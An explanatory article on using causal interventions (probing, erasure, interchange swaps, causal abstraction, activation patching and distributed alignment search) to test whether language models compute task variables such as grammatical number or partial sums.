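# Using causal interventions to test for task variables in language models

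## What it means for a model to use a task variable

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. When it answers a question correctly, it may have computed the quantity the answer depends on, or it may have recalled an answer from its training data. Researchers use causal interventions to tell these cases apart. They change some of the numbers inside the model while it processes an input, let the rest of the network compute as usual, and check whether the answer changes as a stated hypothesis predicts. Causal intervention is a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and processes that cause it.

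The difference matters most on inputs unlike those in the training data. A model that computes the right quantity should handle them, whereas a model that recalls answers has no stored answer to use. If the test resembles the training data, a model can score highly and still fail on such inputs.

### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a series of additions to a running vector. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text: a head gives every position it can see a weight, and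 adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the vector at the current position. A feedforward block then processes each position separately and adds its own result. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

Researchers call the running vector $h$ the residual stream. The numbers in this vector and in the network's other internal vectors are the network's activations. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

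Models that generate text from left to right can attend only to the current position and earlier ones. Given "The keys to the cabinet", such a model predicts the next word from the vector at "cabinet". To affect that prediction, information about "keys" must reach "cabinet" through attention, either directly or through the words in between. The information is therefore at particular layers and positions, where a researcher can look for it and change it.

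### One variable and several ways to get it right

A task variable is a quantity on which the correct answer depends. The standard example is the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). An English present-tense verb agrees with the head of its subject, here "keys", so the choice between "is" and "are" depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural. Replacing "keys" with "letters" doesn't change the correct verb, but replacing it with "key" changes the verb to "is". The singular noun "cabinet" doesn't affect the correct verb, even though it is right next to it. Linguists use the term "attractor" for a noun that comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number.

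A model could arrive at "are" in several ways, which form a range from the most particular to the most general:

- **Verbatim recall.** The sentence occurred in the training data and the model reproduces it.
- **A stored link.** The model has tied a particular input, say the phrase "keys to the cabinet", to the answer "are", and gives that answer in any surrounding text. It does not compute the number of the subject.
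- **A local rule.** The model applies a rule that holds only for a limited class of inputs. "Agree with the most recent noun" is such a rule. It succeeds on "The keys are" and fails on "The keys to the cabinet are".
- **A general variable.** The model computes the number of the subject, whatever the subject is and wherever it stands, and the same internal quantity then governs the choice of verb in every case.

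The first two both produce a memorised answer, and sceptics about language models have often started from them. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner treat memorisation as a useful null hypothesis, one to rule out before accepting a more flattering explanation. It is a serious hypothesis because deep networks can learn the answers to millions of randomly labelled items, where there is no principle to discover. But recall alone can't fully explain language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) points out that these models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and that their capacity for memorisation is limited. The more serious sceptical position, in the middle of the range, is that models succeed by interpolation, handling inputs sufficiently similar to their training examples and failing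 on the rest.

### Why a correct answer often settles little

One obstacle is that test items leak into training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examines a benchmark made of bugs from public code repositories. It reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could, for some tasks, reproduce either the original human fix or specific details of the problem statement word for word. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports similar evidence for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When researchers hide one answer option, leading commercial models reconstruct it far more often than chance allows.

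Such findings show that a model was exposed to test items, but exposure alone may not explain its score. Experiments that deliberately add test items to the training data come closer to explaining it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews several, including one in which Yao and colleagues added translation pairs from a test to the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Measured translation quality rose well above the models' actual ability, and it rose more for the larger models.

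Even on new test items, a simple cue may happen to match the right answer. Linzen and colleagues measured how often this happens for subject-verb agreement. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, on about 121,500 sentences from Wikipedia. The network received each sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on only 0.83% of about 1.21 million test sentences. A comparison network that received only the common nouns, in order, was wrong on 4.2%. It did this well without verbs, prepositions or other signs of sentence structure because most sentences are short and most subjects are close to their verbs.

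The two networks performed differently only on the difficult sentences, where the last noun before the verb was an attractor. On these, the full network erred in 6.5% of cases with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones, while the network that saw only common nouns erred in 46.4%. The rule "agree with the most recent noun" is wrong on all of these sentences. Networks can therefore solve the task in quite different ways and still reach an overall accuracy in the high nineties, and nearly all of the evidence that distinguishes these ways comes from a small minority of sentences.

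Better tests use sentences on which recalling familiar phrases helps little. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews a study in which Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of their test sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, as in Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The networks lost only a little accuracy. Later transformers did even better and handled several attractors at once.

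But a model can pass one such test and fail a closely related one. In another study that Millière describes, GPT-2 had to choose reflexive pronouns such as "himself". It performed at ceiling when no other noun came between the pronoun and the noun it referred to. When another noun did intervene and the pronoun referred to the subject, GPT-2 performed at chance, because it tended to choose a pronoun that agreed with the closest noun. A researcher who had tested only the easier sentences would have concluded that GPT-2 followed the general rule.

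Failures can also mislead. Several transformers did worse than chance on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", but another model, Chinchilla, outperformed people when Lampinen gave it a few example sentences first. The earlier failures had looked like a basic limit of the architecture. Behavioural tests rule out rival explanations one cue at a time, and only for cues the experimenter has thought of, which is the main reason for looking inside the model.

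### Carrying a quantity and relying on it

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model computes the number of the subject. Two things then have to be true of some activation inside it. The information condition requires that the activation carry the quantity, so that someone who knew the activation could tell whether the subject was singular or plural. The use condition requires that the model rely on this information in producing its answer. Both come from philosophical theories of representation, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned them into tests that one can run on a language model. Millière and Buckner set out the same pair with grammatical number as their example. (Harding adds that an activation must be able to misrepresent the quantity, a demand that *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects; whether causal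 use amounts to representation is a separate dispute.)

The usual test of the information condition is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from activations. They run the model on many sentences, record the activations at one layer and position, label each with the number of the subject, and train the classifier on part of this collection. If it then predicts the labels on the remaining part, the activations carry the information. Harding states the condition in terms of mutual information,

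$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $Z$ is the property, $h$ the activation, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The difference is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. A probe's average error sets an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains, and so a sufficiently accurate probe guarantees that the mutual information is at least a certain size.

An accurate probe guarantees only that a property can be predicted from the model's activations. The probe is an extra classifier that researchers attach to a finished model, and the model doesn't use its output. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond uses the word. Millière distinguishes two ways in which an accurate probe can mislead. The model may contain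 the information without using it, or the probe, which learns from labelled examples, may have picked up the property from incidental patterns, so that its accuracy reflects its own training more than the model's. This worry is greater for more powerful probes, because activations preserve most of what was in the original sentence, and a strong enough classifier could in principle recover nearly anything that can be worked out from that sentence.

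Testing the use condition requires a definition of cause. Millière and Buckner take theirs from interventionism, a view in the philosophy of science associated with James Woodward. On this view, X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y with everything else in the system held fixed. An activation meets this standard if changing only that activation changes the verb. A correlation between the activation and the grammatical number of the subject is not enough.

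Harding's version of the use condition follows this pattern. A model uses information in an activation if reducing that information, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, makes the output worse in an expected way. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If the intervention changes this to 50% on each, the model has lost the distinction between singular and plural, as expected if it relied on that information. The output may also count as worse if the intervention puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", but the distinction is then intact, so the intervention must have disturbed something else.

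The intervention must leave everything else unchanged because an intervention aimed at number might also scramble the model's information about which noun is the subject. This mistake is harder to notice because the probabilities would again move to 50% each, even though the loss of subject information caused the shift.

### Erasing grammatical number from BERT

In 2018, as Millière recounts, Giulianelli and colleagues intervened on grammatical number in an LSTM. They nudged its activations towards the value that a probe associated with the correct number, and the network made fewer agreement errors. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues instead removed information about number from BERT, a transformer with 12 layers and 768-dimensional residual-stream vectors. BERT predicts a masked word from the words on both sides, so the task was to choose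 the right form of a masked verb in Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected.

The erasure worked by repetition. Lasri and colleagues trained a linear probe to read number from the activations at one layer. A linear probe depends on a single direction in activation space, $\theta$, and they removed that direction from every activation $r$ by projection:

$$r' = \left(I - \frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}}\right) r$$

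They then trained a fresh probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could recover the number. This took 17 to 70 directions for nouns, depending on the layer. After this erasure, they ran the remaining layers and measured how much accuracy BERT lost on the verb. The table gives the loss as a share of all test sentences, for erasure at the subject noun and at the masked verb.

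| Layer of erasure | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Masked verb | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A loss of 0.32 is large for this task. About 32% of the subjects in the Wikipedia collection are plural, so a model that always chose the singular would be wrong about 32% of the time. BERT is normally close to perfect on these sentences, so the strongest erasures left it little better than that model.

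The grammatical number that the model uses is at the noun in early layers and at the verb by the last layers, which fits a transfer of information between them. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb position from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10%, but when they stopped every position from attending to the noun, it fell by up to 40%. Much of the information evidently travels through other words in the sentence.

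The zeros in the upper row also show that one condition can hold without the other in a single experiment. Probes could decode a noun's grammatical number almost perfectly at every layer of BERT, including the last four. But erasing it from the noun in those four layers had no effect on the verb prediction, so the model no longer relied on it for this prediction by then. A probe alone would have given the same result at layer 11 as at layer 3.

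Lasri and colleagues checked whether removing dozens of directions does general damage by removing equal numbers of random directions. The loss never exceeded 0.06 and was zero at most layers. Removing directions from verb probes at the noun also did no harm, nor did removing directions from noun probes at the masked verb, which suggests that BERT encodes number differently for the two. Harding sees two weaknesses in this kind of erasure. It removes only what a linear probe can find, so a non-linear probe may still recover the property. It may also remove other information, since the directions that carry number may carry something else too. The random-direction test only partly addresses the second concern, because it shows that the choice of directions matters but not that the chosen directions carried only number.

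Even on a generous reading, the erasure result doesn't distinguish a general variable for the subject's number from the rule "agree with the most recent noun". Erasing the subject's number would disable the general variable, but it would also disable the rule whenever the subject is the most recent noun, which is the case in most sentences. The evidence against that rule in BERT still comes from the model's behaviour on sentences with attractors. Erasure also tests only whether the model does worse, while a hypothesis about a variable should predict a specific change in output. If the activation for a plural subject is replaced with one for a singular subject, the model should switch from "are" to "is".

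## Stating the rival hypotheses and choosing inputs that separate them

To predict the effect of such a replacement, researchers write the hypothesis as a high-level causal model, a small diagram of variables with a rule for working out each one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) divides these variables into inputs, outputs and the intermediate variables between them. In the agreement example, the words are the inputs, the verb is the output, and the number of the subject is the only intermediate variable. The model for the rival rule, "agree with the most recent noun", has the same structure, but its intermediate variable is the number of the most recent noun.

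Addition is a clearer example than grammatical number because each hypothesis can predict a different answer, whereas grammatical number and the verb form each take only two values.

### Predicting the result of a swap

Suppose that a network adds three numbers, $a+b+c$, and never makes a mistake. The Stanford AI Lab uses such a network to introduce the method. One hypothesis is that the network first adds $a$ and $b$, and then adds $c$ to the result:

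$$S = a + b, \qquad \text{answer} = S + c$$

The network might instead keep the three numbers separate until the last step, or recall a stored answer for each sum it has seen. All of these hypotheses predict 6 for 1+2+3 and 15 for 4+5+6, so the network's answers to familiar sums can't show which is right. They predict different results when a researcher changes something inside the network halfway through the calculation.

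The change is an interchange intervention, or swap, which needs two inputs. The base is the input the network is processing, here 1+2+3. The source, here 4+5+6, supplies the replacement activations. The researcher runs the network on the source and records its activations at a chosen place, such as one layer and position. They then run it on the base, replace the activations at the same place with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

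To get the prediction, the researcher makes the same swap in the causal model. $S$ is 9 on the source and 3 on the base. Putting 9 in place of 3 gives 9+3, so the answer should be 12. Other hypotheses about the replaced activations (the "state") lead to other answers:

| What the state holds | Sum after the swap | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 9+3 | 12 |
| The finished answer | 15 | 15 |
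| Only $a$ | 4+2+3 | 9 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 1+2+3 | 6 |

An answer of 12 is informative because neither input would normally produce it. A model that had stored the answers to the two sums, 6 for the first and 15 for the second, would not produce 12.

An answer of 15 is much weaker evidence. A state that holds $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately, before any adding, also gives 15, because the swap transfers all the information about the source that the network needs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, criticise an experiment on factual recall for a similar reason. Its only prediction was that the model would give the source's answer. A causal model that always returns the source's answer makes the same prediction without describing how the network found it.

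### The definition of causal abstraction

One successful swap tests the hypothesis on only one pair of inputs, but the hypothesis is about the network in general. Informally, a high-level causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the model always has the same effect as changing the matching state in the network. An alignment map specifies which state matches which variable.

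For swaps, the definition is short. Let $N$ be the network, $H$ the causal model, $X$ one of its variables and $\Pi_X$ the matching state. Then for every base $x$ and every source $x'$,

$$N_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \Pi_X(x')}(x) = H_{X \leftarrow X(x')}(x)$$

The left side is the network's answer to the base input when its state comes from the source input, and the right side is the causal model's answer after the same swap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition to locate variables in language models and scores entries by how often the expected change occurs.

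The relation must hold for every ordered pair of base and source inputs. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ each run from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million such pairs. In practice, researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the share that agree.

The general definition covers any change to the activations, including changes that no source input would produce. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write it as

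$$\tau\left(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\right) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\left(\tau(x)\right)$$

Here $I \leftarrow i$ sets the activations $I$ to the values $i$, and $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the high-level variables. Changing the network, running it and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the change first and making it in the causal model.

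Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the inputs to translate a model's states into values of an intermediate variable. The states that occur on 4+5+6 and 1+8+2 both get the value 9, because $a+b$ is 9 on both inputs. These states may be very different vectors, but if $a+b$ is the variable, swapping either one into 1+2+3 must change the output to 12. If the same vector occurred on two inputs with different values of $a+b$, no translation would be possible and the hypothesis would fail.

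### Choosing pairs that give each rival its own answer

The pair 1+2+3 and 4+5+6 separates the four hypotheses in the table, but not others that are just as natural. Each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so swapping $a$, $b$ or $c$ alone gives 9, and swapping $a+b$ or $b+c$ gives 12. The Stanford AI Lab's pair, with 1+3+5 as the base and 4+5+6 as the source, is better because only $a+b$ gives 14, although $a$ alone and $b+c$ both give 12.

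A swap adds to the base answer the differences for whichever numbers the state holds, so the remedy is to choose differences whose sums never coincide. With 1+2+3 as the base and 2+4+7 as the source, the differences are 1, 2 and 4, and every hypothesis of this kind has its own answer:

| State holds | nothing used | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ | $c$ | $a+c$ | $b+c$ | $a+b+c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
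| Answer | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Random pairs of inputs often fail to separate the hypotheses. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, warns that naive ways of sampling source inputs can leave out crucial cases or include too few of them. One of its tasks is two-digit addition, where the variable is whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. Suppose the base is 17+25, whose units carry, and the source is 30+47, whose units don't. If the network uses the variable, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. With 38+44 as the source, whose units also carry, the predicted answer would be 42 whether or not the network used the variable.

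For this reason, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) reports success rates only for swaps that involve a change in the output label. A pair for which one hypothesis predicts no change is still useful when a rival hypothesis predicts one. If the base is 1+2+3 and the source is 2+1+9, swapping in a state that holds $a+b$ should leave the answer at 6, while a state that holds only $a$ should give 7 and one that holds the finished answer should give 12. *MIB* also discards pairs if the model gets either input wrong without intervention. This makes the predictions cleaner, but the findings then apply only to inputs the model handles correctly.

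Some tasks have too few possible answers for one pair of inputs to separate every rival hypothesis. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) studies a model that directs a robot to one of two locations. The paper's causal model has three variables: where each object is, which object the instruction asks for, and where that object is. Replacing the first with its value from a source input should send the robot to where the originally requested object stands in the source layout. Replacing the second should send it to the newly requested object in the original layout. With only two locations, different variables sometimes predict the same movement, so the study makes the same swap in three comparisons and identifies the variable from the pattern of results.

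The same approach works for subject-verb agreement. With "The keys to the cabinets" as the base, a researcher can swap in a state first from "The key to the cabinets" and then from "The keys to the cabinet". If the state holds the subject's number, only the first source should change the predicted verb from "are" to "is". If it holds the number of the most recent noun, and the verb depends on that number, only the second source should.

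### What the sum of two numbers leaves open

Even a well-chosen pair leaves two alternatives to the hypothesis that the network has computed $a+b$ and holds the result in the state. One is that the state holds $a$ and $b$ separately and later layers add them. With the original pair, swapping both numbers gives 4+5+3, which is again 12, and the two hypotheses also predict the same output for every other pair. A further test has to look inside the state for a part that changes $a$ alone. Swapping only that part would give 4+2+3, or 9, but no such part exists if the state holds only the sum.

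Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test on two networks, with opposite results. The first was a small network that received two pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. They found a part of the activations that behaved like the variable "the first two objects match", then searched inside it for a smaller part that held the identity of the first object. Swapping the best candidates produced the predicted answer only 50 to 51% of the time, which is chance for a true-or-false task.

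The second network was a version of BERT that classified whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differed in a single word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". One part of the activations behaved perfectly like the variable "the first word entails the second". But this part contained a smaller one that held the identity of a single word, and swapping it gave the predicted answer in 97 to 98% of cases. The part that seemed to represent a relation between the words stored the two words themselves, much as a network might store $a$ and $b$.

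The positive result for BERT is stronger evidence than the negative result, because a failed search may only mean that the method was too weak. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with four objects and also got results near 50% when they tried to swap the first object's identity. Their additional experiments suggested that the network's activations did encode this identity, but that the search lacked the capacity to isolate it.

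The other alternative is that the network looks up $a+b$ in a stored table. If both numbers run from 1 to 10, a table with 100 entries is enough, and a state that holds the result will pass every swap. No choice of pairs within that range can distinguish lookup from addition, because a rule in a causal model only maps values to values, and a complete table of sums gives the same mapping as addition. The swap can therefore show that the network has an intermediate variable with the value $a+b$, but not how the network computed it.

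To learn more, the researcher has to add variables to the hypothesis, such as the carry in 17+25. A network that recalled 42 as a whole would not need to represent the carry separately. Even if intervening on the carry has the predicted effect, the network may have either calculated the carry or looked it up in a smaller table of digits.

### When the variable is a position and the answer is a name

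In the agreement example, the subject's number determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". If these are the only two answers, no pair of inputs can distinguish a state that holds the number from one that holds the chosen verb. Researchers therefore often use the indirect object task, in which the variable and the answer are different kinds of thing.

A typical prompt is "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". Sutter and colleagues use a slightly longer version. The correct continuation is "Juana", the name that occurs only once. A simple causal model of the task first computes whether the answer is the first or the second of the two names at the start, then retrieves the name in that position. The position is the intermediate variable, and the name is the output.

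A source with different names separates them. In "Mary and John found a mango. Mary gave it to", the answer is "John", the second name. If the state holds the position, the swap tells the later layers to retrieve the second name from the base, and the answer becomes "Kristi". If the state holds the name itself, the answer becomes "John". A source that keeps the original names and changes only the giver can't make this distinction:

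| What the state holds | Source: "Mary and John found a mango. Mary gave it to" | Source: "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana gave it to" |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the answer | Kristi | Kristi |
| The name | John | Kristi |
| Nothing that the network uses | Juana | Juana |

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses pairs of the second kind, which keep both names and change only which one is repeated. These pairs are suitable for finding activations that reverse the answer, but they don't show whether those activations hold a position or a name.

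Wu and colleagues looked for both variables in GPT-2, which solved 96% of their prompts without any intervention. They examined the activations at the last word of the prompt, from which the model predicts the name. Swapping a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0) gave the answer predicted for position in about 70% of cases, compared with about 11% for the same swap just before that layer. The name emerged from layer 9 onwards, after position, which fits the two-step causal model.

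The evidence is stronger for the position than for the name. Swapping the position should make the model output the other name in the base prompt, which need not be the answer to either prompt. Swapping the name should make it output the source prompt's answer, but swapping many other states near the end of the network would do the same. The 70% figure is well below the model's accuracy on the task, so one direction in one layer doesn't fully account for how GPT-2 uses position.

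### The choice of variables

Every test so far starts from variables that the researcher has chosen. One objection to the whole method is that this choice, which must come before any causal inference, is partly subjective. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they ask whether obesity causes death, because the question has no definite meaning until they specify what would change a person's weight, and how. In a network, the researcher knows exactly which activations a swap replaces, but the label given to the variable can be ambiguous. Although "$a+b$" has a precise meaning, "truthfulness" could stand for many different variables.

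Researchers also have to choose the right level of detail for a variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to call the crimson colour the cause, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, the pair $(a, b)$ is too detailed a variable if the rest of the network responds only to the sum. Researchers also cannot list every candidate. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, because one can always add useless steps.

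A practical response is to test several causal models on the same network. For the task with four objects, Geiger, Wu and colleagues compared a model that computes both matches, one that computes only the first match, and one that stores the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. All three solve the task perfectly. The table shows the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer in a network with 16 neurons per layer, for one size of state.

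| Causal model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First match only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These scores may be somewhat inflated, because they come from the same swaps that guided the search for the state. But the search had the same chance to succeed with each model, and in layer 1 it failed with the third. The comparison was less decisive for BERT, where a model based on the relation between the two words reached 1.00 in layer 9, but a model that stored only the first word reached 0.96. A result this close is a reason to look inside the state, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues then did.

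Pîslar and colleagues made this comparison for $a+b+c$. They trained GPT-2 small on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes, then tested seven causal models at each layer: one for each single number, one for each sum of two, and one for the full sum. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the full sum. Among the sums of two numbers, $a+b$ fitted best, probably because the network processes its input from left to right and has no access to $c$ when it processes $b$.

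The model for the full sum, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, passed at every layer, including the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. It passed because a large enough state carries everything about the source, whether or not the network has computed the sum. This is also why 15 was such weak evidence in the first example. If the researchers had tested only this model, they would have found a perfect score in layer 1 and might have concluded that the network finishes the sum there.

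Between layers 4 and 11, every other model was only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues take this to mean that the network is at different stages of the sum for different inputs, and they propose assigning different inputs to different causal models. Combining models in this way explained more inputs at high levels of accuracy than any single model did. It also gives the researcher more freedom to fit the results, because the procedure assigns inputs to a model according to how well swaps between those inputs already match the model's predictions.

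Comparisons of this kind reduce the subjectivity but don't remove it. The researcher still decides which models to compare, and the best of them may be wrong in a way that the comparison doesn't expose. Proofs also show that very different causal models can fit the same network if the alignment map is flexible enough. But anyone who thinks a better variable is missing can challenge the choice experimentally by writing down that variable's causal model, finding pairs on which it predicts a different answer, and running the swaps on the same network.

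## Finding the variable inside the model and measuring a swap

To run such a swap, a researcher has to know which activations to replace. A model with 7 billion parameters may have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at every token position, and the causal model doesn't specify where a variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, is represented. Researchers usually swap whole vectors first to find the layers and positions that matter, then look for a smaller part of the vector that by itself behaves like the variable.

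### Swapping whole activations

In this example, the base is "The keys to the cabinet" and the source is "The key to the cabinet". The researcher replaces the base's residual-stream vector at one layer and position with the source's, then records how far the prediction moves from "are" to "is". Repeating this for every layer and position gives a grid of effects. If the model carries the subject's number from the noun to the last word, the large effects should be at "keys" in early layers and at "cabinet" in later ones.

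This procedure is called activation patching, a term that also covers replacing activations with zeros, averages or random noise. According to *MIB*, one reason to take the replacement from another input instead is that the component actually takes that value on some input, whereas it may never take a constant or noisy one.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) describes the residual stream as a bottleneck. Information from the input has to be in the stream at some position in every layer, or it can't reach the next layer and affect the output. If the grid shows no effect at any position in a layer, the information is probably either spread over several positions or at a position the experiment missed.

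Each cell of the grid needs its own run of the model. With 32 layers and 20 positions, that is 640 runs for each pair of inputs, which is feasible. The connections between individual attention heads and feedforward blocks are far more numerous, so researchers often estimate their effects with a method called attribution patching. If $m$ is the score of interest, such as the model's preference for "is" over "are", the estimate for an activation $h$ is

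$$\Delta m \approx (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot \nabla_h m$$

The gradient gives the effect of a very small change, and the formula scales it up as if the effect grew in proportion to the change. A few passes through the model are then enough to estimate the effect for every component. *MIB* notes that the approximation is poor, and that averaging the gradient over several steps between the two inputs improves it.

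The grid locates a site but not the variable within it, as a multiple-choice task in *MIB* shows. The prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour it is, and lists four colours, each with a letter. The causal model has two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter to output. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, swapping the whole vector at the best site gave the answer predicted for swapping the letter in 100% of cases, but the answer predicted for swapping the position in only 77%. Swapping the whole vector can't transfer the position without also transferring the letter.

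### Restoring an activation and corrupting one

Researchers often use a clean input, on which the model gives the answer of interest, and a corrupted input, on which it doesn't. They can swap activations in either direction. In a restoring experiment, they run the model on the corrupted input and replace one activation with its value from the clean run. If the answer returns, that activation was enough to restore it in an otherwise corrupted run. In a corrupting experiment, they run the model on the clean input and replace one activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the answer disappears, the original activation was necessary for the answer.

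Restoring a value and corrupting it can give different results. The subject's number may reach the end of the sentence through two words, with either copy being enough. Restoring one copy then recovers the answer, but corrupting one does no harm because the other remains. The answer may instead depend on two quantities at different positions, both of which the corrupted input changes. Corrupting either one then destroys the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it.

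| How the answer depends on two activations | Restoring one | Corrupting one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Answer returns | Answer survives |
| Both are necessary | Answer stays wrong | Answer disappears |

Finding no effect in one direction is weak evidence that the model ignores an activation. *MIB* raises the same problem for methods that test connections one at a time, since the effects of changing each connection separately may not predict the effect of changing several together.

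When both inputs are ordinary sentences, a single swap corrupts the evidence for one answer and restores the evidence for the other. For example, the model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". If copying an activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from "are" to "is", that activation was enough to produce "is", and the rest of the network wasn't enough to keep "are".

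The choice of source also affects what the experiment tests. In the indirect object task, a source that replaces one name with a random one tests how the model prefers the right name to a name that isn't in the prompt. *MIB* points out that this differs from producing the right name.

### Choosing a part of the vector

The simplest parts to try are single neurons, meaning individual coordinates of the vector. A researcher who swaps neurons assumes that the network keeps each variable in its own set of coordinates. Geiger and colleagues give a small network for which this is false. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold a rotated version of the inputs:

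$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, and it is always right. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If $h_1$ held the first input, swapping in its source value would make both inputs 1, and the output would be "true". But the swap gives $h_1 = 0.60$ and leaves $h_2 = 0.94$. Their sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the output stays "false".

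The network does encode the first input, but along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Swapping only the component along that direction changes the state to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88 and the output is "true", so a researcher who had tried swapping only neurons would have rejected a correct hypothesis.

Several methods look for such directions, and each depends on a different assumption:

| Part to swap | How researchers find it | What has to be true |
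|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Learn which coordinates to swap | The variable has its own coordinates |
| Difference-of-means direction | Subtract the average activation for one value from the average for the other | The two values differ by a roughly constant shift, and other differences average out |
| Probe direction | Train a linear probe and take its weights | The direction that best separates the values is also the one later layers use |
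| Principal components | Find the directions along which activations vary most | The variable accounts for much of the variation |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Train a second network, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary | A few of those directions match the variable |
| DAS subspace | Learn the directions whose swapping gives the predicted answers | The variable lies in a linear subspace |

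Only the last method uses the effect of swaps to construct the directions. The others construct directions in another way or use an existing set, although researchers may then use swaps to choose among them.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, is the method with which Geiger and colleagues searched the network that compared four objects. It represents a subspace by a matrix $Q$ with $r$ rows, which are perpendicular directions of length 1. The product $Q^\top Q$ projects a vector onto the subspace, and $I - Q^\top Q$ keeps the remainder. A swap takes the part inside the subspace from the source and everything else from the base:

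$$h' = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,h_{\text{source}}$$

For example, let the base activation be (3, 1), the source activation (1, 5), and the subspace the single direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projection of the base onto this direction is (2, 2), which leaves a remainder of (1, −1). The projection of the source is (3, 3). The new activation is therefore (1, −1) + (3, 3) = (4, 2). Swapping only the first neuron would give (1, 1), and swapping the whole vector would give (1, 5).

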